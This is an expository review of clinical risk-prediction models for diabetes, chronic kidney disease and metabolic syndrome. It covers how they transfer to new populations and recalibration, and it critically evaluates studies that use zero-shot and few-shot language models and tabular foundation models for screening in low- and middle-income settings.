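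*Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making* (Siwingwa, Mutale and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on the same patients. The researchers followed adults with HIV in Lusaka, Zambia, for 144 weeks to see who developed metabolic syndrome, a combination of conditions such as a large waist, high blood pressure and raised blood sugar. Of the 854 with complete data, 182 developed it. They left out every measurement that defines the syndrome, and the main remaining inputs were age, sex, alcohol use and the amount of HIV in the blood.

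The support vector machine had the highest AUC on the test group, 0.642, followed by logistic regression at 0.633 and XGBoost at 0.596. The test group contained only 54 people with the syndrome, and each AUC has a margin of error of more than 0.08, so the methods cannot be ranked from these results. None of them worked well. The best models had a Brier score of 0.16, only slightly better than the 0.167 that a constant prediction would have scored.

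Siwingwa and colleagues appear to have swapped their columns of positive and negative predictive values. They report positive predictive values above 80%, which would be remarkable for such weak models, but their sensitivities and specificities imply values of 23–35%, exactly the figures they give as negative predictive values.

Logistic regression also did well in Mirzapur on the inputs closest to a questionnaire (personal details, habits and medical history). Its balanced accuracy of 82.9% was the highest of the 12 methods that Kabir and colleagues tried. With all 24 inputs, which include blood and urine tests, CatBoost, another method that combines decision trees, came first with 84.5%. It reached 89.2% only on inputs that the researchers had selected using the whole dataset, and that was the highest of many attempts without pathology tests. In *LLM4CKD*, though, Kabir and Munira found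 that logistic regression tended to have worse Brier scores than a neural network and the stronger tree-based methods when they trained each on 32 or fewer records. They mostly used default settings, and the differences come from the same 284 people.

Complex models have an advantage when inputs interact, for example if a large waist raised the risk of diabetes much more in young people than in old ones. Logistic regression misses such a pattern unless researchers add a term for it. But estimating an interaction takes many people with each combination of answers, and a dataset with 112 cases has only a few in most combinations. Kabir and colleagues also converted every input to categories, such as "aged 50–60", which hides gradual changes in risk that decision trees and neural networks could otherwise detect. This fits the result from villages near Hyderabad, where a random forest had no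 clear advantage over logistic regression even with more than 5,000 people.

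## Using a model on a different population

Even a well-built model can fail when a clinic uses it on people unlike those in its training data. Researchers call this difference dataset shift. They look for its effects by testing the finished model on people from a different place or source, which is called external validation.

### Three kinds of shift

Sometimes two populations differ only in the share of people who are ill. Diabetes may be more common in a town than in a nearby village, while people with the disease give similar questionnaire answers in both places, and so do people without it. A model built in the town then ranks the villagers just as well, with the same AUC and the same sensitivity and specificity at any cut-off, but the risks it predicts for them are too high.

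The mix of people may also differ, even if people with the same answers have the same risk in both places. Suppose 5% of adults under 50 and 20% of those aged 50 or over have diabetes, and a model gives exactly these risks. In a village where half of the adults are 50 or over, its AUC is 0.67. Where 90% are, its AUC is only 0.54 because most people have the same score, although every predicted risk is still correct. Ill people can differ in severity too. A model trained on patients with advanced kidney disease will rely on signs that people with early disease do not have.

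A model is hardest to correct for a new population when the inputs relate to the disease differently there. If a BMI of 24 carries a higher risk in India than in Denmark, a model built in Denmark gives BMI the wrong weight for people in India. It then ranks them poorly by risk, even if its predictions are right on average.

These differences usually occur together, but a validation gives some clues about which ones matter. A difference in the share of ill people cannot by itself lower the AUC. If the AUC does not fall and only the predicted risks are wrong, a simple correction may be enough.

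### Correcting for a different share of ill people

The correction multiplies everyone's odds of disease by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

A prediction combines how common the disease is with how strongly a person's answers point to it. If only the disease's prevalence differs in the new population, multiplying the odds of every prediction by the same factor corrects them. That factor is the prevalence odds in the new population divided by those in the training population, where prevalence odds are the share of people with the disease divided by the share without it.

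In the Mirzapur file, 39.4% of people have CKD, compared with 22% in the survey behind it. The prevalence odds are 0.651 in the file (112 / 172) and 0.282 in the survey (0.22 / 0.78), so the odds predicted by a model trained on the file should be multiplied by 0.282 / 0.651 = 0.433. A predicted risk of 50%, which is odds of 1, becomes odds of 0.433, or a risk of 30%. Likewise, a risk of 20% becomes 10%, and one of 80% becomes 63%.

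The formula assumes that people with the disease give the same mix of answers in both places, and that people without it do too. The Mirzapur file violates this assumption because it is missing everyone aged 60 or older without CKD. A model trained on it might give a 65-year-old a risk of 95%. The correction would lower this only to 89%, although 46% of people aged 60 or older in the survey had CKD.

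A clinic also needs to know the local prevalence, which is hard to estimate if it cannot test for the disease. If staff assumed 22% when the true prevalence was 15%, they would estimate the risk for the person in the first example at 30% instead of 21%. To estimate a prevalence of about 22% to within 4 percentage points, researchers would have to test a random sample of about 410 adults.

### One Dutch score in nine populations

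In *Risk Scores for Type 2 Diabetes*, Glümer, Vistisen and colleagues (2006) tested a risk score from Rotterdam on 29,758 people aged 30 to 65 without known diabetes. The data came from DETECT-2, an international collection of surveys that measured glucose after a sugary drink. The score gives 5 points to men, 5 for a BMI of 30 or more, 4 for taking blood-pressure medicine and 2 for every five years of age from 55. Under the score's rule, anyone with more than 6 points should have a blood test.

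| Population | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam (original) | 0.68 | 78% | 55% | – |
| Denmark | 0.69 | 42% | 84% | 17% |
| Spain | 0.66 | 43% | 82% | 20% |
| Australia | 0.70 | 49% | 83% | 18% |
| United States | 0.68 | 57% | 72% | 31% |
| South Korea | 0.60 | 21% | 90% | 11% |
| India | 0.54 | 12% | 93% | 8% |
| Cameroon | 0.53 | 17% | 92% | 9% |
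| Nauru and Tonga | 0.62 | 51% | 65% | 38% |

In Denmark, the score ranked people as well as it had in Rotterdam, but its sensitivity fell from 78% to 42%. The age range is a likely reason, since the score gives no points for age below 55. Lowering the cut-off would not help much, because a cut-off of 5 points would flag every man.

In India, the score did little better than chance. It flagged 7.7% of people and found 11.5% of the cases, while testing the same number at random would have found 7.7%. Someone under 55 can pass the cut-off only with at least two of the score's other characteristics (being male, having a BMI of 30 or more and taking blood-pressure medicine). The Indian participants had an average BMI of 23.1, and only 7.6% took blood-pressure medicine.

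The relation between BMI and diabetes also differed. In Denmark, the odds of undiagnosed diabetes were 7.4 times as high in people with a BMI of 30 or more as in those below 22.5. In India they were only 1.1 times as high, although this estimate is imprecise (0.45 to 2.67) because few Indians had a BMI that high. Indians with a BMI between 22.5 and 24.9 already had 1.9 times the odds of those below 22.5. The odds of undiagnosed diabetes rose steadily with age in Denmark, but in India they were highest among people in their fifties.

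The result for Cameroon is much less certain. Only 0.9% of the 1,363 participants, about 12 people, had undiagnosed diabetes, so a sensitivity of 17% means the score found two of them.

### Scores in African populations

In later studies of African populations, risk scores ranked people better, but their predicted risks had large errors. *Validation of prevalent diabetes risk scores based on non-invasively measured predictors* (Osei-Yeboah, Kengne and colleagues, 2023) tested six scores on 4,843 Ghanaians without known diabetes, some living in Ghana and others in Europe. By HbA1c, 4.6% had diabetes. The AUCs ranged from 0.70 for the Rotterdam score to 0.75 for one from Cambridge, and the scores generally overestimated risk. All six ranked people poorly when diabetes was defined by fasting glucose instead.

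The same scores performed differently among Ghanaians living in Europe and those living in Ghana. The Rotterdam score had an AUC of 0.72 in Europe and 0.64 in Ghana, while the SUNSET score had an AUC of 0.70 in Europe and 0.78 in Ghana. Participants in Europe had a higher average BMI (29.4, compared with 24.9) and more often had high blood pressure. In Europe, 46.4% had taken a diabetes test in the previous two years, compared with 5% in Ghana, so European clinics had probably already found more of the easily recognised cases.

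The African Diabetes Risk Score, which uses age, waist and high blood pressure, is the only one of these tools developed in sub-Saharan Africa. *HbA1c comparable to fasting glucose in the external validation* (Royce, Cronjé and colleagues, 2024) compared it with three other scores among 937 Black adults in South Africa's North West Province. Its AUC was 0.77 against fasting glucose, versus 0.69 to 0.75 for the others, and 0.79 against HbA1c, versus 0.77 to 0.79 for the others.

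These AUCs are probably too high. The study collected data in 2005, 2010 and 2015. Royce and colleagues used the 2005 answers for people who never had diabetes, but for those who did, they used the answers from the year it first appeared. People whose diabetes first appeared in 2015 were therefore recorded as ten years older than they were in 2005, and all four scores use age as an input.

European models sometimes work at least as well in Africa as in Europe. In *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia*, Fortuin-de Smidt, Wennberg and colleagues (2026) followed 1,607 Ghanaians in Ghana and Europe, 515 Black South Africans in Soweto and 3,044 people in northern Sweden for about seven to ten years. They tested how well five models predicted who would develop prediabetes or diabetes. The AUCs were 0.62–0.67 among the Ghanaians, 0.59–0.63 in Soweto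 and 0.59–0.61 in Sweden.

The mix of people may explain why the models did no better in Sweden. Most of the Swedes were close to 43 years old (standard deviation 5 years, compared with 11 among the Ghanaians). A narrow age range lowers the AUC because a model has less to distinguish people by. The models were also built for diabetes, not prediabetes, and their AUCs for diabetes alone were above 0.7 in all three groups.

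### FINDRISC in Latin America

*Diagnostic accuracy of the Finnish Diabetes Risk Score (FINDRISC) for undiagnosed T2DM* (2018) tested FINDRISC on 1,609 adults in Peru, 71 of whom had undiagnosed diabetes according to a glucose test taken after a sugary drink. FINDRISC had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.68 for a Latin American version and 0.64 for a score developed in Peru, so the local scores did no better. With 71 cases, each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.07, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

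*FINDRISC in Latin America*, a later review by Carrillo-Larco, Aparcana-Granda and colleagues (2020), concluded that nobody had validated the original model in the region. It found four studies, including the Peruvian one, with 7,502 people in Peru, Venezuela and Colombia. All four had used FINDRISC's inputs to fit a new model. Such studies show that the questions are informative in Latin America, but not that the Finnish weights are accurate in that population.

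None of the four studies reported calibration, so a clinic cannot tell whether the predicted risks are accurate. The studies were also small, with between 20 and 105 cases each. In the smallest, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC in men ran from 0.57, which is nearly useless, to 0.92, which is excellent.

### Questionnaire models built on larger datasets

Kokkorakis, Folkertsma and colleagues (2023), in *Effective questionnaire-based prediction models for type 2 diabetes across several ethnicities*, trained a logistic regression with ten questionnaire inputs on 472,696 White participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The model's AUC was 0.90 in that group, 0.86–0.89 in five other ethnic groups in the same study, and 0.92 among 168,205 people in the Netherlands.

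These figures are much higher than those for FINDRISC or the Rotterdam score, but the task was much easier. The people with diabetes had already been diagnosed, and the researchers excluded anyone with high blood sugar but no diagnosis, the people a screening programme needs to find. Some inputs, such as blood-pressure medicine and aspirin, may also reflect treatment that followed the diagnosis. The five ethnic groups all lived in Britain and had the same health service. The study therefore provides little evidence about undiagnosed diabetes in a country such as Ghana or India, and Kokkorakis and colleagues call for further study of undiagnosed cases.

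In *External validation of the Hong Kong Chinese non-laboratory risk models*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested two models for prediabetes or diabetes on 919 adults without a diagnosis in Hong Kong. The participants, recruited mostly through primary care clinics, were given blood tests. The models used inputs such as age, waist-to-hip ratio, sleep and fruit consumption. The logistic regression had an AUC of 0.739, and the machine-learning model had an AUC of 0.744.

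The predicted risks were much too low for the clinic patients. In the population survey used to develop the models, about 15% of people had undiagnosed prediabetes or diabetes, compared with 53% of the clinic patients, who were also about eleven years older on average. Cheng and colleagues found that the best cut-off for the logistic regression was a predicted risk of 17.7%, but 33% of the patients below it had prediabetes or diabetes.

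This was the only external validation among the four studies in *Machine learning-based risk prediction models for type 2 diabetes in primary care* (Ravi and Olickal, 2026), which reviews the literature up to 2025. The studies came from Hong Kong, Sweden, Canada and Saudi Arabia, all high-income places. The Saudi study checked its final model against an American risk score instead of a blood test, so it measured only how well the model and the score agreed.

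For CKD, accuracy dropped sharply at a new site. Kabir and Munira report that a model trained on the Mirzapur file had a balanced accuracy of 90.4% in cross-validation but 79.33% on the Indian hospital dataset. The higher share of ill people in the hospital dataset (62.5%) cannot explain the drop, because balanced accuracy at a fixed cut-off does not depend on prevalence. It probably happened partly because the cross-validation figure was too high, the hospital patients were different, and the Indian dataset does not record some of the inputs, such as sleep.

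The drop is more worrying because the Indian dataset mostly compares very ill patients with healthy people, which should make it the easier of the two. TabPFN, the neural network for small tables, reached 94% on it when given only 32 of its records. On this evidence, 32 local records were more useful than 284 from another country.

Kabir and Munira also used a file of 56 patients, all with CKD, from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates. It can measure only sensitivity, and a model that flags everyone would score 100%.

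### Recalibration

Recalibration keeps a model's weights and corrects its predicted risks using test results from the new site. The usual method is:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Changing a alone multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, as the prevalence correction does. Changing b, the slope, makes the predictions more or less spread out. Neither changes how the model ranks people as long as b is positive, so recalibration cannot improve the AUC.

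Royce and colleagues changed only the parameter *a*. Before the change, the African Diabetes Risk Score predicted 15% as many cases as fasting glucose found, and afterwards it predicted 101%. The American Diabetes Association's score was harder to correct, predicting 6.4 times as many cases as fasting glucose found before the change and still 2.8 times as many after it.

The way the factor was calculated may partly explain the problem. Royce and colleagues based it on the model's average prediction, which gives too small a correction when predictions vary widely. Suppose that a score gives half of the people a risk of 50% and the other half 99%, while only 12% are ill. The average prediction is 74.5%, so the factor is 0.047. Applying it changes the two risks to 4.5% and 82%, which still average 43%. Software can avoid this by searching for the value of a that makes the average corrected prediction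 match the observed share of ill people.

Fortuin-de Smidt and colleagues changed both a and b. The original FINDRISC had a slope of 0.39 among the Ghanaians, so if it gave one person ten times the odds of another, the real ratio was about 2.5 (10^0.39). After recalibration, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was at most 2.3 percentage points among the Ghanaians and Swedes and 3.4 in Soweto. The researchers measured these gaps in the same people they had used for recalibration, so the gaps would be slightly larger in new patients.

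In Hong Kong, changing the intercept, a, was enough to correct the average risk. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of a Non-Laboratory-Based Risk Model*, split the 919 patients in half, adjusted the model on one half and tested it on the other. The calibration slope was still 0.69, so the highest predictions remained too high and the lowest too low. More extensive changes, such as new weights, did not improve on changing a alone, perhaps because about 460 people were too few to estimate them well.

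Recalibration can also fail. Osei-Yeboah and colleagues used the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, which grows with the gap between predicted and observed risk. Adjusting the value of *a* reduced the statistic from 1,902.5 to 28.6 for SUNSET, but among Ghanaians in Europe it raised the statistic from 97.2 to 119.5 for a score from Kuwait.

### Refitting and borrowing from other data

If the inputs relate differently to the disease in the new population, a model needs new weights. Estimating them takes many more local records than recalibration does. Refitting a score with eight coefficients and an AUC of 0.70 in a population with 10% prevalence would take about 1,500 people, 150 of them with diabetes, by the sample-size formula that gave about 950 people for the Mirzapur inputs. None of the four Latin American studies had that many cases.

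Refitting a model's weights to a new population may improve it only slightly. In Hungary, *Validation of the Finnish Diabetes Risk Score (FINDRISC) in a Central‐European Population* used prescription records to find 279 new cases of diabetes among 2,059 people over eight years. Refitting the weights raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.68, and part of this gain may come from testing the new weights on the people used to fit them.

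Researchers with a small local sample can start from the old model's weights and penalize changes to them during training. The weights then change only where the local data strongly support a change, and they change more as records accumulate. This approach depends on a good starting model.

In their review, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues suggest, but do not test, building a starting model for Latin America by pooling national health surveys, which would provide far more cases than any one study. The surveys would need compatible questions and blood tests, and the model would have to allow different weights for each country, since average weights might suit no country.

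Hospitals that cannot share patient records can use federated learning. Each site trains the model on its own records and sends only the updated weights to a central server, which combines them and returns them for another round of training. In the Canadian study that Ravi and Olickal reviewed, a neural network trained this way did about as well as one trained on all the records together, but a logistic regression lost 8–13% of its AUC. The study did not check calibration. Every site still needs labelled records and the same definitions of each input, so the method does not help a clinic that has never tested its patients for the disease.

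### Missing inputs and different questions

A new site may not have every input that a model uses. In Royce and colleagues' study, family history of diabetes was missing for almost 40% of participants. The two scores that need it could be tested against fasting glucose on only about 420 people, including 49 cases, while the African score could be tested on 720 people, including 100 cases. The AUCs therefore come from different groups, and two of them are based on well under the 100 cases that Royce and colleagues cite as a minimum for validation.

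A recorded "no" can also mean that the person does not know, as with undiagnosed high blood pressure. If clinics have diagnosed only a third of parents with diabetes, two-thirds of people with one diabetic parent would answer "no" when asked about parental diabetes and score 10 points too low on the Indian Diabetes Risk Score. That could move someone from 60 to 50, below the recommended cut-off for a blood test.

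Leaving an input out of a model's formula has the same effect as setting it to zero, which can change everyone's predicted risk. One of the models that Fortuin-de Smidt and colleagues tested uses HDL cholesterol, which lowers the predicted risk as it rises. More than 75% of the Swedish participants had no HDL measurement, so the researchers dropped it. This in effect gave everyone an impossible HDL of zero, and the model predicted 78% too many cases. Among the 664 people with a measurement, the full model predicted 26% too few. Filling in the local average is safer, and fitting a separate version without the input is better still if there are enough records.

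Questions that seem equivalent may not be. Kokkorakis and colleagues matched each British input to the closest Dutch one. In their data, 14% of White British participants took aspirin, compared with 99.7% of the Dutch, which almost certainly reflects a different question or a coding error. The AUC in the Netherlands was still 0.92, because an input that is the same for nearly everyone hardly affects how the model ranks people. It does shift the predicted risks, so researchers who report only the AUC can miss an error like this.

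## Language models as screening tools without training data

Recalibrating or refitting a model requires test results from local patients, and clinics that cannot measure creatinine have few or none. Some researchers therefore skip training. They describe each patient in words and ask a general-purpose LLM, whose training text included a lot of medical material, whether the patient has the disease.

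### From a patient record to a probability

The method begins with text serialization, which turns a row of a table into words. A program can write the row as a list ("History of hypertension: Yes") or as sentences ("The patient has a history of hypertension"), and then adds an instruction. In their CKD studies, Kabir and Munira tell the model that 1 means CKD and 0 means no CKD, and that it must reply with exactly one token, the unit in which an LLM writes, often a short word or part of one.

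Before writing each token, an LLM gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Researchers look only at the scores for "0" and "1". Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *VRLLM*, a study of payment records, give the calculation:

risk = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁)

Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 45%, "0" 30% and all other tokens a combined 25%. The formula gives a risk of 45 / (45 + 30), or 60%, and the program flags anyone above 50%. The method is called zero-shot if the prompt contains no solved examples, and few-shot if it contains a handful of patients with their correct labels.

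The score is the probability that the LLM's next word is "1", not a direct estimate of disease risk. The LLM's training text links chronic kidney disease (CKD) with age, diabetes and high blood pressure, so "1" should be more likely for people with these risk factors. This is enough to rank people by risk. But the prompt doesn't include the local prevalence of CKD, so there is no reason to expect the average predicted risk to be correct.

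Language models sometimes fail even to rank patients by risk. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave two LLMs the vital signs and laboratory values of 660 American hospital patients and asked about sepsis, irregular heartbeat and heart failure. Risk estimates based on token probabilities had an average AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing, and all fell between 32.3% and 33.7%. Asking the models to state a percentage did no better (0.51). An XGBoost model trained on the same patients beat both methods for all three conditions.

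### Nine inputs instead of 24

LLMs seem to work better with yes-or-no risk factors than with hospital measurements. In *From Many to Meaningful* (July 2026), Kabir and Munira tested four LLMs on the 284 people in the Mirzapur file. They gave each model all 24 inputs and then only nine: age, sex, high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia, obesity, red blood cells in the urine, short sleep and a family history of high blood pressure.

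| Model | Balanced accuracy, 24 inputs | Balanced accuracy, nine inputs | Brier score, nine inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.161 |
| Mistral | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.212 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.212 |
| Llama-3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.207 |

Because 39.4% of the people in the dataset have CKD, predicting that risk for everyone would score 0.239. With nine inputs, all four models beat this constant prediction. With 24 inputs, Qwen-3 (0.253), GPT-4o-mini (0.330) and Mistral (0.505) did worse.

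Balanced accuracy can mislead here because it depends on the risk cut-off. With nine inputs, Llama-3 ranked people almost as well as Qwen-3 (AUC 0.816 against 0.836), but it missed most cases because it seldom gave anyone a risk above 50%. It also identified none of the 56 CKD patients from the United Arab Emirates, while Mistral identified all of them when it had every input. A lower cut-off would probably fix Llama-3's missed cases, but a clinic needs patients with known diagnoses to choose one.

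The gap in the Mirzapur dataset inflates the score of even a model not trained on it, because an LLM that treats old age as a risk factor raises no false alarms among people aged 60 or older. Even so, none of the four LLMs matched the 83.5% of the simple rule based on age and high blood pressure.

### The labels behind a training-free method

Kabir and Munira describe the approach as training-free. They did not adjust the LLMs to the Mirzapur data, but they did use the data to decide what to put in the prompt. The nine inputs came from their earlier machine-learning study, which applied ten selection methods to data from the same 284 people, including their CKD labels. The rise from 0.62 to 0.78 therefore depended on blood and urine tests from those 284 people.

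A doctor could have chosen some of the nine selected features without any data, since age, diabetes and high blood pressure are well known to cause or accompany kidney disease. But the doctor might also have included heart disease and a family history of CKD, which the selection dropped, and would probably not have thought of short sleep. A fair test of the claim that the method needs no training data would use a list of features that clinicians wrote before anyone saw the labels.

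Labels may also have influenced the wording of the July prompt. Kabir and Munira refined it through "empirical validation", which normally means trying versions and keeping those that work better. They do not say which patients they used for this.

The hospital dataset from India offers a partial check on the shorter list of inputs, because the researchers chose the list in Bangladesh and then applied the inputs that the Indian records also contain. *LLM4CKD* (Kabir and Munira, September 2026) reports that the shorter list raised Llama-3's balanced accuracy on this dataset from 0.73 to 0.88, made little difference to Mistral, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-3, and lowered Gemma-2's score from 0.90 to 0.82.

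For a site with no labelled records, the real alternative to an LLM is a model built elsewhere. In the July study, the best zero-shot LLM, GPT-4o-mini, had a balanced accuracy of 88% on the Indian dataset, compared with 79% for the model that the researchers had trained in Mirzapur. This is the best evidence for zero-shot screening, although the dataset consists mostly of very ill patients and healthy people.

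The Indian dataset may also have been in the LLMs' training data, because anyone can download it. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested for such memorization. They removed every example of one class from a dataset and asked Claude Opus 4.6, an LLM released in February 2026, to classify the removed rows. A method that learns only from the examples it is given cannot predict a class missing from them, and all eight standard methods scored zero. The LLM classified the removed rows almost perfectly in two well-known datasets, one of them on breast cancer. The CKD studies do not report such a test.

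### A few labelled patients

The September study put labelled patients in the prompt as solved examples and gave the same patients to TabPFN and conventional models. The figures are averages over five random splits of the Mirzapur file, all using the nine selected inputs.

| Labelled patients | Qwen-3, balanced accuracy | TabPFN, balanced accuracy | Small neural network, balanced accuracy | Qwen-3, Brier score | TabPFN, Brier score |
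|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.814 | 0.658 | 0.754 | 0.154 | 0.176 |
| 8 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.752 | 0.161 | 0.170 |
| 16 | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.755 | 0.141 | 0.161 |
| 32 | 0.764 | 0.820 | 0.771 | 0.146 | 0.134 |

With four labelled patients, Qwen-3 does much better than TabPFN. An LLM starts with associations between words such as "diabetes" and "kidney disease", whereas TabPFN receives only columns of numbers and has to infer what each one means from four people. By 32 patients, TabPFN is ahead, but that lead could be chance because each test set had only about 57 people.

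More examples barely improved how well Qwen-3 ranked people. Its AUC was 0.867 with four examples, 0.877 with eight and 0.874 with 32, but its sensitivity fell from 87% with four examples to 51% with eight. The examples mainly changed how readily the model answered "1", and its balanced accuracy changed accordingly. TabPFN's poor result with four patients has a similar cause, since its AUC was already 0.813 while its sensitivity was only 44%. With four examples, the gap between the two models was about five points in AUC, not sixteen.

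Among the other LLMs, Gemma-2 and GPT-4o-mini reached about 0.80 with four examples, and GPT-4o-mini stayed at that level as Kabir and Munira added more examples. Llama-3 and Mistral stayed weaker or got worse.

A programme could obtain 32 labelled patients by sending 32 sets of samples to a hospital laboratory and repeating the abnormal tests after three months, which would cost little compared with running a screening programme. But counting only those 32 patients would understate the data needed, because the researchers had used data from all 284 people to select the inputs for every model in the table.

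### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN is a tabular foundation model. Developers train this kind of network once, on millions of simulated tables, so that it learns how columns and outcomes tend to relate. A user then gives it a table of labelled patients along with a new patient, and it predicts the new patient's risk in one pass, without fitting a new model. It works much like a few-shot LLM but takes numbers instead of words.

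*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) tested whether the risks these models predict are accurate. Real data cannot settle this directly because we can observe only whether a patient has the disease, not the underlying risk. Ebrahim therefore simulated patients with known risks and compared three foundation models with a logistic regression designed for rare outcomes.

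The newest version of TabPFN estimated the true risks about as accurately as the regression in 44 of 48 scenarios, and more accurately in the other four. Those four all had 200 patients and an outcome that affected 3% of them, which resembles a small survey of undiagnosed diabetes. But the two methods needed similar amounts of data to become reliable. With 3,000 patients and an outcome affecting 10%, the regression, TabPFN and one of the other two foundation models each gave well-calibrated risks in only 63–78% of simulated samples.

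Ebrahim also used four real clinical datasets. No model's predicted risks stayed accurate when the share of ill people changed, but recalibration on 500 local patients largely corrected them. Smaller samples can make the predictions worse. In the simulations, recalibrating a model built on 500 patients with data from only 100 more made its predicted risks less accurate.

These models' advantage in ranking seems to depend on the amount of data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports a score of 0.842 for TabPFN-3 and 0.828 for XGBoost on a small diabetes dataset, a difference smaller than the margin of error. On two large databases of intensive-care patients, XGBoost scored higher than TabPFN-3 (0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759). Clinics in LMICs are more likely to have small datasets.

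### Comparison with older points scores

The September study also compared the zero-shot LLMs with the five older CKD scores on the Mirzapur file. The LLMs had balanced accuracies of 0.73–0.79, and the older scores had 0.76–0.81, with the score from Thailand the highest. By this measure, the LLMs were no improvement on scores that can be calculated on paper.

Kabir and Munira nevertheless conclude that the best LLMs give better probabilities, because the LLMs' Brier scores were much lower. The reported differences and the Brier scores from July imply that the five older screening tools had Brier scores of about 0.27 to 0.37. Giving everyone a risk of 50% would result in a Brier score of 0.25, so the comparison makes useful screening tools look worse than no tool.

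One possible reason is that the researchers treated each score as a yes or no. A wrong answer then has a squared error of 1 and a right one has 0, so the Brier score equals the share of wrong answers. This would have worsened the scores' results, but it does not explain the whole gap. Given its balanced accuracy, the Thai score can have been wrong for at most 23% of people, yet its implied Brier score is about 0.28. At least two other scores also have worse implied Brier scores than yes-or-no answers would allow.

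The scores may instead have given risks that were far too low, since many emphasize later stages of CKD. A tool that gave everyone in Mirzapur a risk of zero would have a Brier score of 0.39. Kabir and Munira do not explain how they turned points into probabilities.

Recalibration would remove most of the problem, whatever its cause. If the Thai score has a sensitivity and specificity of 81% each, about 74% of the people it flags in the file have CKD, compared with 13% of the rest. With these two figures as the predicted risks, the Brier score is about 0.15, slightly better than Qwen-3's 0.161. This calculation uses labels from Mirzapur, but so did the choice of inputs for Qwen-3.

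### Changes in wording

A model can give a different answer for the same patient when only the layout of the prompt changes. The September study tested lists and sentences, each as plain instructions and in chat format, which adds the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The table gives zero-shot balanced accuracy with the nine inputs.

| Model | Instructions, list | Instructions, sentences | Chat, list | Chat, sentences |
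|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.50 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | – | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Qwen-3 and Mistral did no better than guessing with a list in chat format, but came close to their best results for the same patients with the same list as plain instructions. A clinic without labelled patients could not tell which format works, so it should expect results anywhere in the whole range rather than the best ones.

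If a model is about to write something other than "0" or "1", such as the start of a longer explanation, both tokens have tiny probabilities. The formula still gives a normal-looking risk because it divides the probability of "1" by the sum of the two. For example, probabilities of 0.03% for "1" and 0.01% for "0" give a risk of 75%. Researchers can catch this by also checking the two tokens' combined probability.

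Munira and Kabir (2026), in *Does Country Matter?*, changed only the country named in the prompt. They began with 156 people from the Mirzapur file, 65 with CKD and 91 without, whom both Qwen-3 and Mistral had classified correctly when the prompt named Bangladesh. They then replaced Bangladesh with each of 25 other countries.

| Country in the prompt | CKD cases Qwen-3 still found (of 65) |
|---|---|
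| Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, China, United States | 65 |
| Finland | 59 |
| Sri Lanka, France, Switzerland | 57 |
| Afghanistan | 51 |
| Norway, Iceland | 50 |

The pattern does not match CKD prevalence. Norway, Iceland and Finland all have relatively little CKD, but Qwen-3 missed far fewer cases with Finland than with the other two. Mistral was steadier and lost only two cases, both with Iceland.

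Qwen-3 correctly classified all 91 people without CKD whichever country the prompt named. A general shift towards "0" would produce the same result, so it does not establish that the predictions were stable across countries. Suppose the word "Norway" lowers z₁ − z₀ by 0.5 for everyone, which multiplies the odds by 0.61. A person with a risk of 58% falls to 46% and is no longer flagged, while a person at 30% falls to 21% and remains unflagged. Mistral made the opposite error when the prompt named the United Arab Emirates. It still found all 65 cases but wrongly flagged 20 of the 91 people without CKD.

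Because Munira and Kabir started with people whom both models had classified correctly, changing the country could only make the results worse. Some of the 47 cases outside this group might have been flagged if the prompt had named another country. The experiment therefore measures how easily answers change, and the loss of sensitivity across the whole dataset could be smaller. Still, a programme that moved from Bangladesh to Sri Lanka and updated the country in its prompt could change who gets a kidney test without anyone intending it.

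### Poverty as a stand-in for illness

Zero-shot screening looks less promising in larger samples. In *Can Zero-Shot LLMs Predict Child Malnutrition?*, Kabir and Haque (2026) applied the same method to 17,106 Bangladeshi children in national surveys, asking GPT-4o-mini which were stunted (much too short for their age) based on facts about the mother, the birth and the household. Stunting is not a chronic disease of the kind clinics screen adults for, but the inputs are typical of questionnaires in LMICs.

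The LLM had an AUC of 0.632, compared with 0.685 for a random forest trained on the survey. Their balanced accuracies were almost equal (58% and 57%), but only because the random forest used a cut-off that missed three-quarters of the stunted children.

GPT-4o-mini flagged every child in the poorest fifth of households, although only 45% of them were stunted. In the richest fifth it found only 25% of the stunted children. Without household wealth in the prompt, the model still flagged 94% of the poorest children who were not stunted, presumably because facts such as the mother's schooling and the type of toilet also indicate poverty. Within each wealth group its AUC was between 0.56 and 0.58, so distinguishing poor households from rich ones accounted for much of its overall accuracy.

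For chronic disease, this bias could run in either direction. If an LLM's training text associates diabetes with wealth and excess weight, the model may miss lean, poor patients, as a BMI cut-off does. The CKD studies do not break down their results by income, and 284 people would be too few to do so reliably.

### Newer models and other languages

The LLMs in the CKD studies were far weaker than the best models available in late 2026. The studies used small versions of Qwen-3, Llama-3, Mistral and Gemma-2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and GPT-4o-mini, a low-cost model from 2024. Stronger models might interpret a patient's answers better, but in tests on tables and questionnaires, newer models have improved less than their progress on other tasks would suggest.

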